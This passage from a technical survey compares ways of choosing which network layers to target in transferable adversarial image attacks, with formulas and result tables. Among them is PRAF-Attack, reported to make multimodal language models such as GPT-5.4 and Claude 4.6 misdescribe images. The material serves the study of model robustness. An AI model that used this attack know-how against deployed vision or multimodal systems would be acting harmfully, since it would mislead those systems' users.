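| 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The attacks on layers 2 and 3 each produce a peak, while the curve for layer 4 rises slowly to the end, so the rule selects layer 3. Real curves may be less clear. Huang and colleagues read the peaks off a plot and don't define a peak numerically, so two testers could disagree about whether a small bump counts.

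The rule needs no target, but it requires attacking every candidate layer. For GoogLeNet, which has 13 candidates, each image takes 10 steps for the guide and 130 for the attacks.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, using each as the surrogate against the other three. With I-FGSM as the guide, the rule gave layer 4 for ResNet18 and SENet18 and layer 6 for DenseNet121. Each was the best layer against all three targets, so the selection loss was zero. For GoogLeNet, it gave layer 9, but layer 3 was best.

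| Target, attacked from GoogLeNet | Ordinary I-FGSM | Rule's layer (9) | Best layer (3) | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.9% | 34.0% | 32.7% | 1.3 points |
| SENet18 | 55.6% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 1.3 points |
| DenseNet121 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.6 points |

The percentages are the target's accuracy after the attack. The rule chose a layer six positions from the best one but still achieved 94% to 97% of the possible improvement over I-FGSM, because selection loss depends on the difference in strength between the two layers, not on how far apart they are. If strength barely changes with depth, even a distant layer is nearly as strong as the best one, but if it changes sharply, even a neighbouring layer can be a poor choice.

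The largest loss in the paper, 7.3 points, is between layers 8 and 9 of GoogLeNet with the Carlini-Wagner attack as the guide. The gap there is probably only seven images.

The next table covers the five guides for which the paper compares the chosen layer with the best one. Each row covers 12 surrogate-target pairs. FGSM is the single-step attack that I-FGSM repeats.

| Guide | Pairs with no loss | Mean loss | Largest loss |
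|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 9 | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |
| MI-FGSM | 9 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
| DeepFool | 9 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| FGSM | 5 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 0.9 points | 7.3 points |

The loss is at most 1.3 points in 58 of the 60 cases. This is a good result but weak evidence for the rule, because Huang and colleagues tested it on the same four models in which they had noticed the link between late peaks and transfer. A much simpler rule, attacking the layer two-thirds of the way through the paper's list, would also have done well, since it gives the same layer as the last peak in three of the four surrogates.

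The chosen layer also depends on the guide. With FGSM, the paper uses layer 6, the final fully connected layer, for ResNet18 and SENet18. It shows disturbance curves only for I-FGSM, so a reader can't check how the FGSM curves led to this choice.

Huang and colleagues justify the rule with their three-factor explanation. A peak suggests that the attack still has room to improve on the guide, and a later layer makes the flat approximation of the decision boundary more accurate. But the ratio measures only the size of the shift, and Li and colleagues found that shifts straying from the guide transfer worse. A tester can also calculate how far the shift goes along the guide, as a multiple of the guide's own shift:

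R_L(k) · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two shifts at layer k. If the ratio is 2 and the cosine is 0.5, the attack has doubled the shift without getting any further in the guide's direction. A peak of that kind would be a poor reason to choose a layer.

### The fall in spread

For dispersion reduction, Lu and colleagues suggest looking at how much the attack lowers the standard deviation of a layer's features. The tester attacks each layer in turn and looks for the largest drop, preferably measured as a fraction of the layer's standard deviation on the clean image.

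Profiling the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 takes 1,300 steps per image at the paper's setting of 100 steps per layer. Fewer may be enough, since Lu and colleagues found that 20 steps of dispersion reduction did more damage to detectors than 500 steps of the output attacks. A tester who profiles with 20 steps should check on a few images that the layers rank in the same order at 100 steps.

The evidence is a single VGG-16 sweep, in which the fall in spread and the damage to the targets both peaked in the middle layers. Lu and colleagues applied the rule loosely, using the curves to justify attacking "one of the middle layers" of each surrogate, though they report the fall in spread only for VGG-16.

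In the earlier three-layer comparison by Jia and colleagues, choosing the middle layer made the attack up to 5.3 points less effective with VGG-16 and up to 9.0 points less effective with ResNet-152. We can't tell whether the fall in spread would have identified a better layer, because the comparison doesn't include it.

The signal is also specific to dispersion reduction, so it may not suit an attack with another loss.

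### Separate classes and large displacements

Inkawhich and colleagues looked for properties that could explain why some layers work better than others for their 2019 Activation Attack. They first measured how well each layer separates the classes. The angle between the features of two clean images x and z is

arccos( f_L(x)·f_L(z) / (‖f_L(x)‖ ‖f_L(z)‖) ).

A layer separates the classes well if this angle is, on average, much larger for images from different classes than for images from the same class. Checking this takes only forward passes on clean images, so it needs much less compute than rules that require attacking every layer.

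On CIFAR-10, the classes separated late in DenseNet-121 and earlier in VGG19, which is also where the attack worked best in each network. But the layer with the largest gap between the two angles was not always the best one to attack. Training a classifier separates the classes by the final layer, so this measure alone will tend to favour late layers, including those too specific to the surrogate.

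The second measurement is how far the attack moves an image along the first two principal components of the clean data, the two directions in which those data vary most. If v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors in these directions and d is the change caused by the attack, the displacement is

√( (v₁·d)² + (v₂·d)² ).

Inkawhich and colleagues expected a larger displacement to make an image more likely to cross a decision boundary. Calculating the displacement requires a ten-step attack on each layer.

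In VGG19, layer 6 produced the largest displacement and was also the best layer to attack. In DenseNet-121, displacement was large for layers 16 to 21, where transfer was strongest, although it was not largest at layer 21, the best layer to attack. The images from these layers also tended to be closer to the originals in pixel space, so the large displacements were not simply the result of larger pixel changes.

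On ImageNet, the match was looser. Among the DenseNet-121 layers that separated the classes somewhat, layers 10 to 15 produced larger displacements than later ones. This correctly suggests avoiding layers near the end of the network, but Inkawhich and colleagues thought layer 7 was arguably the best. They also found that no layer separated the ImageNet classes well, so a tester who required good separation would have had none to choose.

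Inkawhich and colleagues say none of these results are "absolutely conclusive". They don't say how to weigh the two measurements when they disagree, so a tester has to use judgement. The strongest support is their test on house numbers, but it didn't include a full sweep of layers, so the selection loss can't be calculated.

### Separable, but not too close to the output

A 2020 study by Inkawhich and colleagues addresses the bias towards late layers by adding a second condition. A good layer should separate the classes, but its features should not yet follow the surrogate's output too closely.

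To measure both properties, the study trains a small classifier g_{L,c} for every layer L and class c, which estimates the probability that a feature map comes from class c. For one image, collect the raw scores of these classifiers over all the chosen classes and turn them into a probability distribution p. Do the same with the surrogate's output scores for those classes to get q. The discrepancy at layer L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

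Σ p_c · ln( p_c / q_c ),

averaged over 500 images. Low discrepancy means high correlation with the output. Suppose there are two classes and the surrogate gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the classifiers at an early layer give 0.6 and 0.4, the discrepancy is 0.31. If those at a later layer give 0.85 and 0.15, it is only 0.01.

The study measures class separability by perturbing an image in very small steps until a classifier is 99.9% confident in a chosen class. Separability is the average number of steps needed to reach another class minus the number needed to reach the image's own class.

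In DenseNet-121, VGG19 and ResNet-50, correlation with the output began to rise sharply just after the layer that was best for targeted attacks. The rule is therefore to attack the layer just before this rise, provided that the classes are well separated there. Maps of the pixels that matter most to the classifiers show a similar change. In DenseNet-121, these pixels cover large parts of the image at early layers, but near the best layer they concentrate on the regions that also matter to the final output.

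The study found these patterns after running the sweeps. It did not use the bend in a new surrogate's curve to choose a layer and then test that choice, so the selection loss was not measured. Knowing the best layer in advance also makes it easier to see a bend there in a curve that rises throughout.

Separability helped indicate which surrogate to use. VGG19 separated the ImageNet classes much less than ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 did, and its best attack averaged 2.3% targeted success, compared with 18% for ResNet-50 and 34% for DenseNet-121.

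The result for DenseNet-121 also depends heavily on the measure. The 2019 paper found no well-separated layers in this network on ImageNet, but by the 2020 measure its features were generally the most separable of the three. Trained classifiers can evidently detect class information that average angles between feature maps don't reflect.

This rule takes a lot of computation. With ten classes and 14 positions in ResNet-50, it requires 140 classifiers, and covering all 1,000 classes would require 14,000. Each classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units and takes the whole feature map as input. At ResNet-50's best layer, the map has 200,704 values, so each classifier's first layer needs about 40 million weights, more than the whole of ResNet-50. A sweep against a few spare models would often take less computation. The rule is easier to justify for someone who already needs the classifiers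 for the study's attack, although the attack uses them only at the layer it targets.

### Matching the width of a CLIP embedding

Aich and colleagues choose a layer by its width. Their attack, GAMA, trains a generator with losses that directly compare the surrogate's features with CLIP's embeddings of images and text. The features and embeddings must have the same length, so if the CLIP model outputs 512 numbers, the tester picks a surrogate layer that also outputs 512.

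This takes almost no effort, because the tester only has to read the network's specification. But the width is a technical requirement of the loss and doesn't indicate which features transfer. It also doesn't identify a single layer. VGG19's last eight convolutional layers, half of the total, have 512 channels. In ResNet-152, all eight blocks of the second group output 512 channels. DenseNet-169 reaches 512 at the end of its second dense block and again a quarter of the way through its third.

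GAMA did well in tests on other datasets and tasks. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Pascal VOC as the training data, it lowered the average mAP of four object detectors from 59.4 to 12.1, while Zhang and colleagues' attack, which uses a hand-picked layer, lowered it to 26.4. When both were trained on MS-COCO, the results were closer, at 11.7 for GAMA and 12.9 for Zhang and colleagues' attack. With VGG19 and MS-COCO, another attack with a hand-picked layer beat GAMA, lowering mAP to 11.3 compared with GAMA's 18.7.

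These results don't isolate the effect of the layer, because the losses differ too. Replacing CLIP's ViT-B/16 with ViT-B/32, which also outputs 512 numbers, raised a ResNet-50 target's score on Pascal VOC from 41.2% to 67.1%. The attack became much weaker although the required width was the same, which suggests that the losses matter a great deal. Testing the rule would require training GAMA at several 512-channel layers of VGG19 and comparing the results.

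### Agreement between gradients

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a more recent rule in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Their PRAF-Attack is designed to make multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text, describe one image as if it were another. The surrogates are three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and the small multimodal model InternVL-3-1B.

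The rule favours layers whose gradients point in much the same direction as the gradient of the final embedding. The tester takes a clean image x and an image t that shows the intended content, then does the following:

1. For each surrogate, calculate 1 − cos between the final embeddings of x and t. Average this over the surrogates and take the gradient g with respect to the pixels of x.
2. For layer L of surrogate n, average the features of all image patches, calculate 1 − cos between the averages for x and t, and take the gradient g_{n,L} in the same way.
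3. Score each layer by S(n, L) = g·g_{n,L} / (‖g‖ ‖g_{n,L}‖).
4. Rank the layers of all the surrogates together and attack those ranked first, third and fifth, along with the final embeddings.

All the gradients have the same shape as the image, so the score can compare layers of any size, even from different networks. Computing it requires only one gradient per layer, without running an attack first. PRAF-Attack as a whole takes 109.3 seconds per image, 3.9 seconds more than M-Attack, the method it builds on.

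PRAF-Attack repeats the selection at the start of each of its three stages. Since it uses the same clean image and the same full-resolution target image each time, the ranking should not change unless random cropping affects it. The paper also describes the ranking inconsistently, as based on gradients in the method section and on the similarity of the features themselves in the ablation section.

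Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the attack with and without layer selection on 100 pairs of images, with a budget of 16 out of 255. An attack succeeded if a language model rated the target's descriptions of the perturbed image and of image t as at least roughly similar.

| Target | Full attack | Without layer selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 36% |
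| Gemini 3.1 | 76% | 51% |
| Claude 4.6 | 76% | 60% |
| Average | 81.4% | 62.8% |

Removing layer selection weakened the attack more than removing either of its other two components, and those two removals left averages of 77.6% and 76.2%. The drop from removing layer selection was smallest for LLaVA, perhaps because its image encoder is a CLIP model, like three of the surrogates. Final embeddings may transfer well enough between such similar encoders.

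An average drop of 18.6 points is too large to be noise, but it may not show that gradient agreement finds the right layers. If the version without selection attacks only the final embeddings, the drop measures the benefit of attacking any intermediate layers at all. That benefit could be large, since Wang, Ge and colleagues found that intermediate features work better than outputs for targeted attacks. A fairer test would attack three intermediate layers in both versions, choosing them by gradient agreement in one and at random in the other.

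Gradient agreement also seems to contradict the 2020 rule, which avoids layers that follow the output too closely. This may be because g averages over five surrogates, so a layer whose gradient suits only its own network's output will usually score lower than one whose gradient also suits the other four. With a single surrogate, gradient agreement loses this safeguard and may simply favour late layers. Even with five, a surrogate with unusually large gradients could dominate the average, so it would be worth scaling each gradient to the same length before averaging.

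The rule doesn't directly apply to attacks that push features away from their clean values. The gradients are usable at the clean image only because t is a different image. Without t, the tester would have to start from random noise.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Work on the surrogate | Evidence about the choice of layer | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last peak in the disturbance | One attack per layer | Selection loss of 0 to 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 | Cross-model |
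| Fall in spread | One attack per layer | Matches the damage in one VGG-16 sweep | Cross-task |
| Class separation and displacement | Forward passes, then one attack per layer | Rough match on CIFAR-10, looser on ImageNet | Cross-model |
| Separable, with low output correlation | One classifier per class and layer | Bend near the best layer in three surrogates | Cross-model |
| Width of the CLIP embedding | Almost none | No comparison between layers | Cross-model, cross-domain and cross-task, as part of GAMA |
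| Gradient agreement | One gradient per layer | Ablation without a fixed or random choice of layers | Multimodal models, as part of PRAF-Attack |

The fall in spread is the only predictor with layer-by-layer evidence from targets that perform a different task from the surrogate, and that evidence comes from a single surrogate. GAMA was also tested across tasks on object detectors, and PRAF-Attack on multimodal models, but those tests measure the whole attack rather than individual layers. None of the papers reports how much weaker the attack is on a cross-task target when it uses the layer chosen by the paper's rule instead of the best layer from a full sweep.

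## Using several layers, or only part of one

If an attack disturbed every layer at once, the tester would not have to choose one. Several papers have tried this or compromised by attacking a few layers, while *NAT* attacks only one unit within a layer.

### Disturbing every layer

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, add up the feature changes at all layers. Their attack, TAP, solves

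maximise Loss(x′) + λ · Σ ‖T(f_L(x′)) − T(f_L(x))‖ + η · S(x′ − x), within the budget ε,

where the sum runs over the layers L. Loss is the surrogate's classification loss, and S rewards perturbations that vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels. The function T replaces each value by its square root and keeps the sign, so that a few very large values don't dominate a layer's distance. The constants λ and η set the balance between the three terms.

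With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255, TAP reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 47.3% for MI-FGSM. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, TAP was slightly weaker than a basic iterative attack on the output. TAP left accuracy at 28.1%, while the basic attack left it at 24.5%.

TAP also requires some choice of layers. Because ResNets have so many layers, Zhou and colleagues used only some of them. In one ResNet they used mostly blocks from the later part of the third group, and in another they used the first two groups. They don't explain why they used late layers in one network and early layers in the other.

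Huang and colleagues compared TAP with their guide-direction attack on the single layer Conv2d_4a, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. TAP reduced accuracy to 21.5% on Inception-v4 and 26.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2, while the single-layer attack reduced it to 16.3% and 21.7%. They reimplemented TAP because no code was available. Their version seems sound, since 21.5% is close to the 22.1% originally reported, although the images and settings differed.

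The single-layer attack in this comparison took its guide from ten steps of TAP, so the result suggests only that the next ten steps do more damage at one well-chosen layer than spread over all of them. The CIFAR-10 results of Huang and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because the single-layer attack there used a plain I-FGSM guide. At the layer picked by their last-peak rule, it beat TAP for all 12 pairs of surrogate and target, by 3.1 to 9.2 points.

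The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gave the opposite result. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TAP fooled VGG-16 on more than 93% of images and the guide-direction attack fooled it on 69%. A poorly suited layer could explain part of that gap. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of layers, because TAP also attacks the output and smooths the perturbation, while the other attack follows a guide.

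### Adding layers one at a time

A better test keeps the loss the same and changes only the number of layers. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, did this with their targeted attack on feature distributions. Write p_L(c | x′) for the probability that the attack's small classifier at layer L gives to the intended class c. With N layers, the attack solves

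maximise (1/N) · Σ [ p_L(c | x′) + η · ‖f_L(x′) − f_L(x)‖ / ‖f_L(x)‖ ].

A greedy search chose the layers, using 200 images and a second model as a stand-in target. It started with the best single layer, then added whichever layer improved the attack most, and continued up to five layers. For the 14 candidate positions in ResNet-50, this takes 14 + 13 + 12 + 11 + 10 = 60 attacks per image, compared with 14 for an ordinary sweep.

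The table shows the layer added at each step and the resulting targeted success, averaged over four ImageNet targets. The perturbation budget was 16 out of 255.

| Layers attacked | Added in ResNet-50 (of 16 blocks) | Targeted success | Added in DenseNet-121 (of 58 dense layers) | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12th | 14.3% | 36th | 21.8% |
| 2 | 7th | 21.0% | 18th | 25.0% |
| 3 | 9th | 23.0% | 28th | 24.5% |
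| 4 | 13th | 28.6% | 50th | 43.7% |
| 5 | 6th | 28.6% | 16th | 44.9% |

The choice of layer to add mattered more than the number of layers. In DenseNet-121, the second and third layers together added less than 3 points, but the fourth, much closer to the output, added 19. The fifth layer added almost nothing in either network.

Using several layers mainly helps to steer the target towards a chosen class. When the attack used one layer of ResNet-50, the targets misclassified 88.1% of images, and using five layers raised this to 92.8%. For DenseNet-121, the rate rose from 91.4% to 93.6%. A tester who only wants to cause errors in similar classifiers gains little from the extra layers.

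Adding the surrogate's classification loss for the intended class also raised targeted success, from 28.6% to 44.0% with five layers of ResNet-50, although the error rate fell slightly. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that attacking several layers of one network worked better in almost all cases than an ordinary attack on the outputs of up to five networks.

### What an attack on the output leaves undisturbed

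To see why the extra layers help, Inkawhich and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the features towards the intended class, in both the surrogate and the target. They defined the disruption at layer L as

p_L(c | x′) − p_L(c | x).

The measure is near 1 if the features at that layer look like those of the intended class after the perturbation but did not before. It was averaged over 5,000 perturbed images per attack.

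A targeted version of MI-FGSM, which attacks only the output, caused high disruption in the last few layers of the surrogate but very little in its earlier layers or anywhere in the target. The attack evidently changed the surrogate's final decision without producing the features that normally lead to that decision. Another network has its own final layers, so a change that works only in the surrogate's last layers is unlikely to make it predict the same class.

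The single-layer attack disrupted the middle layers of both networks, though more in the surrogate. Disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers of both, which shows that features can resemble a class in the middle of a network without producing that class at the output. Adding an earlier layer to the attack increased disruption in the early layers of both networks, adding a later layer increased it in the late layers, and the output term increased it at the very end.

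The attack maximises these same probabilities at the layers it uses, which partly explains the high disruption in the surrogate. The results in the target are better evidence, since the attack never uses the target's features. But the measure detects only movement towards one class. The output attack made the targets misclassify almost half of the images, so it must have disturbed their features in other ways. For untargeted attacks, low disruption by this measure doesn't mean that the target's features stayed intact.

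### The difficulties of a sum

In Inkawhich and colleagues' attack, every layer contributes a probability between 0 and 1 and a relative change, so the terms have similar scales. Raw feature distances vary in scale from layer to layer. If the distances at two layers are 1,000 and 10, increasing the first by 1% adds as much to their sum as doubling the second, so an attack that maximizes the sum may use nearly all its perturbation budget on the first layer.

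Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling every layer's features to lie between 0 and 1, but a layer with more values still tends to have a larger distance.

A product of the layers' sizes avoids the problem. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, look for one pattern δ that excites many layers when the network receives δ alone, without a photograph. They maximise

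log Π ‖f_L(δ)‖ = Σ log ‖f_L(δ)‖.

The gradient of each logarithm is the gradient of ‖f_L(δ)‖ divided by ‖f_L(δ)‖. A 1% increase therefore counts the same at every layer, and multiplying a layer's features by a constant doesn't change the gradient. Mopuri and colleagues found that the product gave stronger perturbations than a sum. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), an earlier version of the idea, attributes this to the product forcing the activations at all layers to rise. This overstates the effect, since the product also rises if one layer's activation halves and another's triples. But the product does penalize activations close to zero at any layer.

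Neighbouring layers can repeat each other even when their scales are equal. In the greedy search, the fifth layer chosen was next to the second in ResNet-50 and two dense layers away from it in DenseNet-121, which may be why it helped so little. Mopuri and colleagues likewise found that using only the last layer of each block worked about as well as using all the layers inside it. PRAF-Attack, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, ranks layers by gradient agreement and skips every other rank to avoid such repetition. But layers ranked first and third can still be neighbours, so requiring a minimum distance in depth would be more direct.

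Attacking neighbouring layers together can still help. When Inkawhich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on only 15 broad classes, the greedy search picked five consecutive blocks, the 11th to the 15th. Against a DenseNet-121 trained on the same classes, the targeted success rate rose from 57.3% with one of these blocks to 75.9% with all five.

Layers can also pull the pixels in opposite directions. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two layers' terms with respect to the image. A small step of size s along g_A + g_B changes the first term by about

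s · ( ‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_B ).

If the gradients have lengths 1 and 4 and a cosine of −0.5, the expression in brackets is 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = −1. The step then reduces the first layer's term, which the attack is supposed to increase.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization Framework* (2026) describes this trade-off for attacks on several surrogates at once. Very similar gradients add little variety, while very different ones conflict, so the method looks for surrogates whose gradients fall in between and adjusts those gradients to reduce conflicts. The paper analyzes surrogates, but the same reasoning should apply to layers. Before running a summed attack, a tester can check for both problems by recording the length of each layer's gradient and the cosine between each pair of gradients.

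### Attacking one neuron

An attack on one layer may change only a small part of that layer. *NAT* begins with an earlier attack, LTP, which trains a generator to maximise the squared distance between clean and perturbed features at one layer of VGG-16. That layer has 512 neurons, where a neuron means a whole channel of the feature map. LTP changed one neuron a great deal and a handful moderately, but left about 424 (83%) largely unaffected. The eight neurons that changed most all responded to similar circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every image.

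A squared-distance loss may encourage the generator to concentrate on any neurons that are easy to excite. A change of 10 in one neuron adds 100 to the squared distance, while a change of 1 in each of ten neurons adds only 10. The generator can therefore increase its score by strongly exciting a few neurons, whether or not other networks depend on similar features.

*NAT* instead trains a separate generator for each neuron j, using only that neuron's squared change, ‖f_L,j(x′) − f_L,j(x)‖². It first trains all 512 generators for about 15 minutes each, or 128 hours in total, then fully trains the 40 that transfer best to a held-out DenseNet-121. The table shows the share of images on which the attack changed the target's prediction, with a budget of 10 out of 255.

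| ImageNet targets | LTP, whole layer | *NAT*, one neuron | *NAT*, up to ten neurons tried in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
| 7 transformers | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |
| 18 hybrid and other networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |

On the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers, where one neuron left 40.9% accuracy, LTP left 50.1% and trying ten neurons left 18.0%.

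The one-neuron column is the fair comparison, because both attacks submit a single image there. In the last column, the attack succeeds if any of ten differently perturbed images fools the target, and ten different attempts would improve almost any attack. A suitable control would be ten LTP generators trained with different random seeds. DenseNet-121 is also one of the 16 convolutional targets, but a single model can't account for gains across all three groups. The gains also don't depend on choosing one particular neuron, since 37 of the 40 generators beat the layer-wide baselines with a single image.

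Both attacks use the same layer of the same surrogate, so depth can't explain the gap of 10 to 18 points between them. This gap is as large as many differences between layers in published sweeps, so a sweep's ranking of layers may partly reflect which neurons the loss affected at each depth. A layer could look poor because the attack excited a few neurons with no counterpart in the target, while better neurons in the same layer hardly changed.

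How an attack weights neurons can matter as much as which ones it selects. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the Feature Importance-aware Attack, which weights a layer's features by their effect on the surrogate's prediction, fooled VGG-16 on 71.2% of images. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack, which changes the weights to suppress features specific to the surrogate, reached 94.1%, about the same as TAP with all layers.

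A tester can check how widely an attack spreads within a layer. Let d_j be the squared change in neuron j, divided by that neuron's variance on clean images. The effective number of disturbed neurons is

(Σ d_j)² / Σ d_j².

For a layer of 512 neurons, this number is 512 if all change equally and 1 if only one changes. Reporting it for each attacked layer would show whether the attack changed few neurons in the weak layers. Repeating the sweep with a loss that spreads the change more evenly would test whether the ranking of layers depends on the spread. *NAT* covers only one layer of VGG-16, so it is unknown how much the spread varies with depth.

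### Across models, but not yet across tasks

There is good evidence that using several layers improves targeted transfer between ImageNet classifiers. It can also help when the target model's classes differ from the source model's. Inkawhich and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet to attack DenseNet-121 models trained on 15 broad classes, each made from a few ImageNet classes. The table averages the results for two of these models.

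| Attack on ResNet-50 | Error | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 36.7% | 20.0% |
| Five layers | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| Five layers and the output | 48.3% | 36.9% |

Here the extra layers raised the error rate by 22 points, far more than against targets with the surrogate's own classes, where the error rate was already close to its maximum. The output term, which had helped with steering between ImageNet classifiers, now weakened the attack on both measures. We would expect this if the surrogate's output is too specific to its own classes. The targets were still classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, so this did not test transfer to a new kind of data.

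*NAT* goes further in that direction with its bird, car and aircraft classifiers, but neither it nor TAP includes a target that does a task other than classification. Mopuri and colleagues attacked classification, segmentation and depth estimation, but they computed a separate perturbation for each task from a model that already did that task. The 2026 physical attack paper reports success on segmentation and depth estimation as well as detection, but its attack was optimised jointly across those tasks, so the result doesn't show that an attack can reach a task it never used. Zheng and colleagues tested a detector and a segmentation model, but their procedure attacks several layers only when the first layer is hard to attack, and both targets came from MAE, whose first layer is easy to attack.

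A direct test could use the ResNet-152 of Zhang and colleagues, where the best layer to attack came after 3, 11 or 50 blocks, depending on the group of classifiers targeted. It would compare attacks on each of these layers alone with an attack on all three together, using the same loss and budget, against all three groups and a set of detectors. The combined attack would ease the trade-off if its worst result across these targets were better than the worst result of each single-layer attack, even if it weren't the strongest attack on any one target.
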